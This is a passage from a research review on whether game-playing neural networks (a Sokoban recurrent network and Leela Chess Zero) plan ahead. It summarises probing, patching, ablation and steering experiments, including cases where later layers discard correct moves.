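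To test whether the decoded plan affects the network's moves or is only a by-product, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the player had to walk to the boxes, and in another 200 a box had to reach a target. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its activations to mark the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the correct direction. The table compares how often the network solved the level by the long route after these alterations and after random ones of about the same size.

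| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random alteration | Box's route | Box's route, random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these plans. The results of random alterations varied widely, so disturbing the network can sometimes divert it without meaningfully changing its plan. The evidence is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where random alterations rarely worked. However, all these levels were simple and made for the experiment.

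Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on standard hard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. They also altered the activations to redirect boxes, trying each of the three other directions. These attempts succeeded 49.3% of the time, and at least one direction worked in 82.5% of cases. Many of the failures seem to have been pushes that would have led to an obvious deadlock, which is a further sign that the network's moves depend on their consequences.

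The plan is 50 steps long, but its length is weak evidence of how far ahead the network has to look, because many of those steps involve no further choice once a box has a clear route.

### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plans without a probe. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means a box there will go in a particular direction, such as right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

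The researchers also worked out how the plans grow:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Small sets of connections extend each path, usually in a straight line, and turn it when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path and erase its last steps, which leaves room for another route.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

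In one test level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network represents both routes at first, but a slight difference between them grows until only one is left. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes remained.

Ablation shows that the network relies on these stored paths. Removing what 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

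They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because it did not find the network holding several plans at once or attaching a value to each. The later work supplies the first of these missing findings by showing that the network produces alternative routes and chooses between them, so it searches in the ordinary sense.

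The second gap is only partly filled. Training penalized every step, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to its target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Choosing the route that connects first is a crude form of evaluation, and it is debatable whether it counts as the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

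Recurrent networks, which keep memory between moves, seem to need fewer layers for this kind of planning. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent Sokoban networks performed best with two to four layers. Networks without memory needed more, and the best of them, with eight layers, still scored lower than the best recurrent network, which had four. So the number of layers is a poor guide to how far a recurrent network can plan over a whole level.

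### Lookahead in Leela's chess network

A chess network that takes one position as input and outputs a move has no such memory, so any lookahead must happen within a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for it in Leela Chess Zero's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it assigns a probability to every legal move. Leela normally uses it to guide a tree search, but the researchers switched the search off.

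Each side's moves are counted separately, so the third move is the player's own second move. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence its choice of the knight move, even though no piece lands on h4 until two moves later.

For the patching experiment, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations into the original run one square at a time. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network's, to avoid simple heuristics that both networks share. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the correct move's probability by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where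 the first move lands, the most influential of the remaining 61 squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

They also found that this information travels through one link in an attention head in layer 12, which has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. Cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. It was smaller in most puzzles, so the network presumably has other routes for the same information.

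Finally, a probe that received the first move's square predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Together, the three results are strong evidence that a later move affects the current choice.

#### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth, though the effects were weaker for moves further ahead. A probe could barely detect the seventh move, but it still did better than a probe of an untrained network.

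The effects also depended on where the pieces went. They were strong when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice, but weak when the player's next move was to the square the opponent had just moved to. The same pattern held for the third and fifth moves and apparently for the seventh, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances. A single figure for how far ahead the network looks would hide these differences.

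Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This shows that the network considers where both lines lead, but not that its calculation of one line draws on the other. The probabilities add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one first move raises that of the rest.

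In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network's calculations for its top two moves are largely separate. They broke down the network's activations into features, many of which represent something recognizable, such as a pawn on a given square. For each of the two moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced it. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average, or by 1.6% when the network scored one move clearly higher. The network's design encourages this separation because it scores each move from the activations on the squares where the move begins and ends. Leela thus appears to work on several moves in parallel and compare them mainly at the end, unlike a program that explores one branch, backs up and tries another.

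#### What the choice of puzzles does to the claim

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They discarded those that Leela's network got wrong. They also discarded those that the weaker network could solve, because a simple heuristic might be enough to solve them. About 22,500 (2.5%) remained. Cruz used the same set for the third and fifth moves, and chose further puzzles for the other moves.

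A few clear cases would be enough to show that the network can look ahead, so this selection doesn't undermine that claim. But because of the selection, the 92% figure doesn't estimate how often the network looks ahead, even in puzzles. The probe also had an easier task than it would in ordinary play, because each puzzle has only one best line and the network had already found the first move of that line.

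The selected puzzles also overrepresent sacrifices like the one on g6. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects are weaker in the remaining 17%. Lookahead may therefore matter less in other kinds of position, or it may work in ways that these experiments miss.

Cruz accepts that the results can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might, for example, recognize a typical mating attack in which h4 is the key square, without working through the moves in order. This is less likely because the same mechanism serves moves at several distances. There is no obvious reason memorized patterns would be so regular.

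Keeping only solved puzzles was sensible, because researchers need to know which line a network is evaluating to know where to look for it. But this excluded all the failures, which researchers need in a depth test to find where lookahead ends.

### Correct answers that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined failures of the same Leela network. They applied its output stage to the activations after each layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get the move preferred at that point. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the rating rose from 351 for the raw input to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network.

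The move often changed between layers, sometimes for the worse. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, the researchers found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", which a middle layer solved but the full network did not. The full network chose the correct move in 23,601 other puzzles that passed the same filters. In every forgotten puzzle, the full network could find the rest of the solution once the correct first move was played.

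About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The network's second output estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

#### Lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

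Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these failures. In the patching experiments, the third move's square still had an unusually large influence. Cutting the single attention link in layer 12 again had a large effect in more than a tenth of puzzles. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of that gap is probably due to the puzzles themselves.

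A middle layer can also find a solution by luck, because the earlier layers prefer aggressive moves and the solution to a chess puzzle is usually aggressive. This may explain some forgotten puzzles, but probably not most of them. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still preferred the correct move after the last attention stage, when it plays far better than in its early layers, and lost it only in the final block of calculations. Some of these answers also depended directly on lookahead. Among puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and the next-to-last layer still preferred the correct move, cutting the one attention link displaced that move 29.9% of the time.

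#### Steering against safe play

To find out what replaced the correct moves, the researchers measured how the moves preferred at each layer affected features such as the safety of the player's king and the threats against the opponent. In late layers, the preferred moves shifted from attack towards safety. The researchers then "steered" the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, chosen to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated these numbers from ordinary games, not puzzles.

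Steering at the next-to-last layer recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributed to the failures. It is weaker evidence that lookahead had produced every recovered answer, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. A more aggressive network will do better on puzzles simply because their solutions are aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how the network implements the preference, and that they ran the steering and patching experiments on only one network.

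The failures don't seem to come from a badly chosen training goal. Leela's network is trained to imitate the results of its own tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move. The network was probably never trained on these positions, and a pattern that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it gives up a win.

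Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer Leela network. White can give checkmate in one move, but the network assigns that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers remove a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rises to 91.7%. Suppressing the network's internal feature for that pawn has almost the same effect. The researchers trace the problem to the network giving too much weight to defence.

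#### Why a failed puzzle says little about lookahead

A depth test scores only the final move, so it would count the forgotten puzzles as evidence that Leela can't detect a mate in two, and Lin and colleagues' position as evidence that it can't detect a mate in one. In both cases, the network had information about the winning move but gave more weight to something else.

The published results also allow an estimate of how common this is. The network failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 general puzzles. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, 519 in total. These figures imply that about 450 of the failures, or 40%, were forgotten puzzles. A middle layer will have solved some of those by luck, so perhaps a third of the failures happened after the network had worked out the answer. The share could be higher on harder puzzles chosen for their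 sacrifices.

Failure is still some evidence, since most of the failed puzzles had no correct answer at any layer. But the final move alone doesn't show whether the correct answer appeared at some layer or never appeared. The problem is worst for sacrifices, which many tests use because the winning move looks bad at first. A network may reject such a move because it didn't look ahead, or because it did and gave the result too little weight.

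### Where internal and behavioural evidence agree and differ

The two kinds of evidence match most closely on thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could decode its plans and how many more levels it solved when it had to wait. The two measures rose together, and the network began to benefit reliably from waiting only once its plans had become fairly easy to decode.

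In both studies, lookahead also fades gradually, which does not look like a search of fixed depth. The influence of a future move on Leela's choice weakens from the third move to the seventh, and other chess networks get worse at puzzles as the checkmate gets further away. The attention link in layer 12 matters more when a puzzle ends in checkmate, and the chess networks that Razlighi and colleagues tested did better on such puzzles than on others.

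Examining a network from the inside can change the explanation for why it fails on large puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their Sokoban network to bigger boards and tested it on zigzag corridors, which are long but straightforward. It solved every corridor on boards up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all larger ones, however long it waited. When the researchers later made its path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. This suggests that it already had a method that would work on bigger boards but its plans had faded over long distances, whereas from the outside the failures looked like a firm limit on planning.

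When the Sokoban network walks in circles, its decoded plans improve by about 1% per step, compared with 0.6% per step at similar points in other levels. Scoring its moves against the shortest solution can therefore be misleading, because it would count each circle as a planning error.

Internal evidence also has gaps. None of these experiments produced a success curve or measured how often a network looks ahead in ordinary play. A probe may fail to find the ninth move only because it is too simple, and patching can miss information that is spread over many squares. Cruz found, for instance, that probes could decode the opponent's moves even though patching showed no clear effect from them. Behavioural tests are much better at covering thousands of varied positions and showing what a system will do.

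Researchers also had to know what to look for. In Sokoban and chess, they could guess that a plan would be stored on the squares it passes through. Language models have no board to organize their activations, and most of those in the depth tests are far larger than Leela's network. But language models may also discard correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a language model's middle layers held the correct answer, but its later layers replaced it when the prompt included examples with wrong answers.
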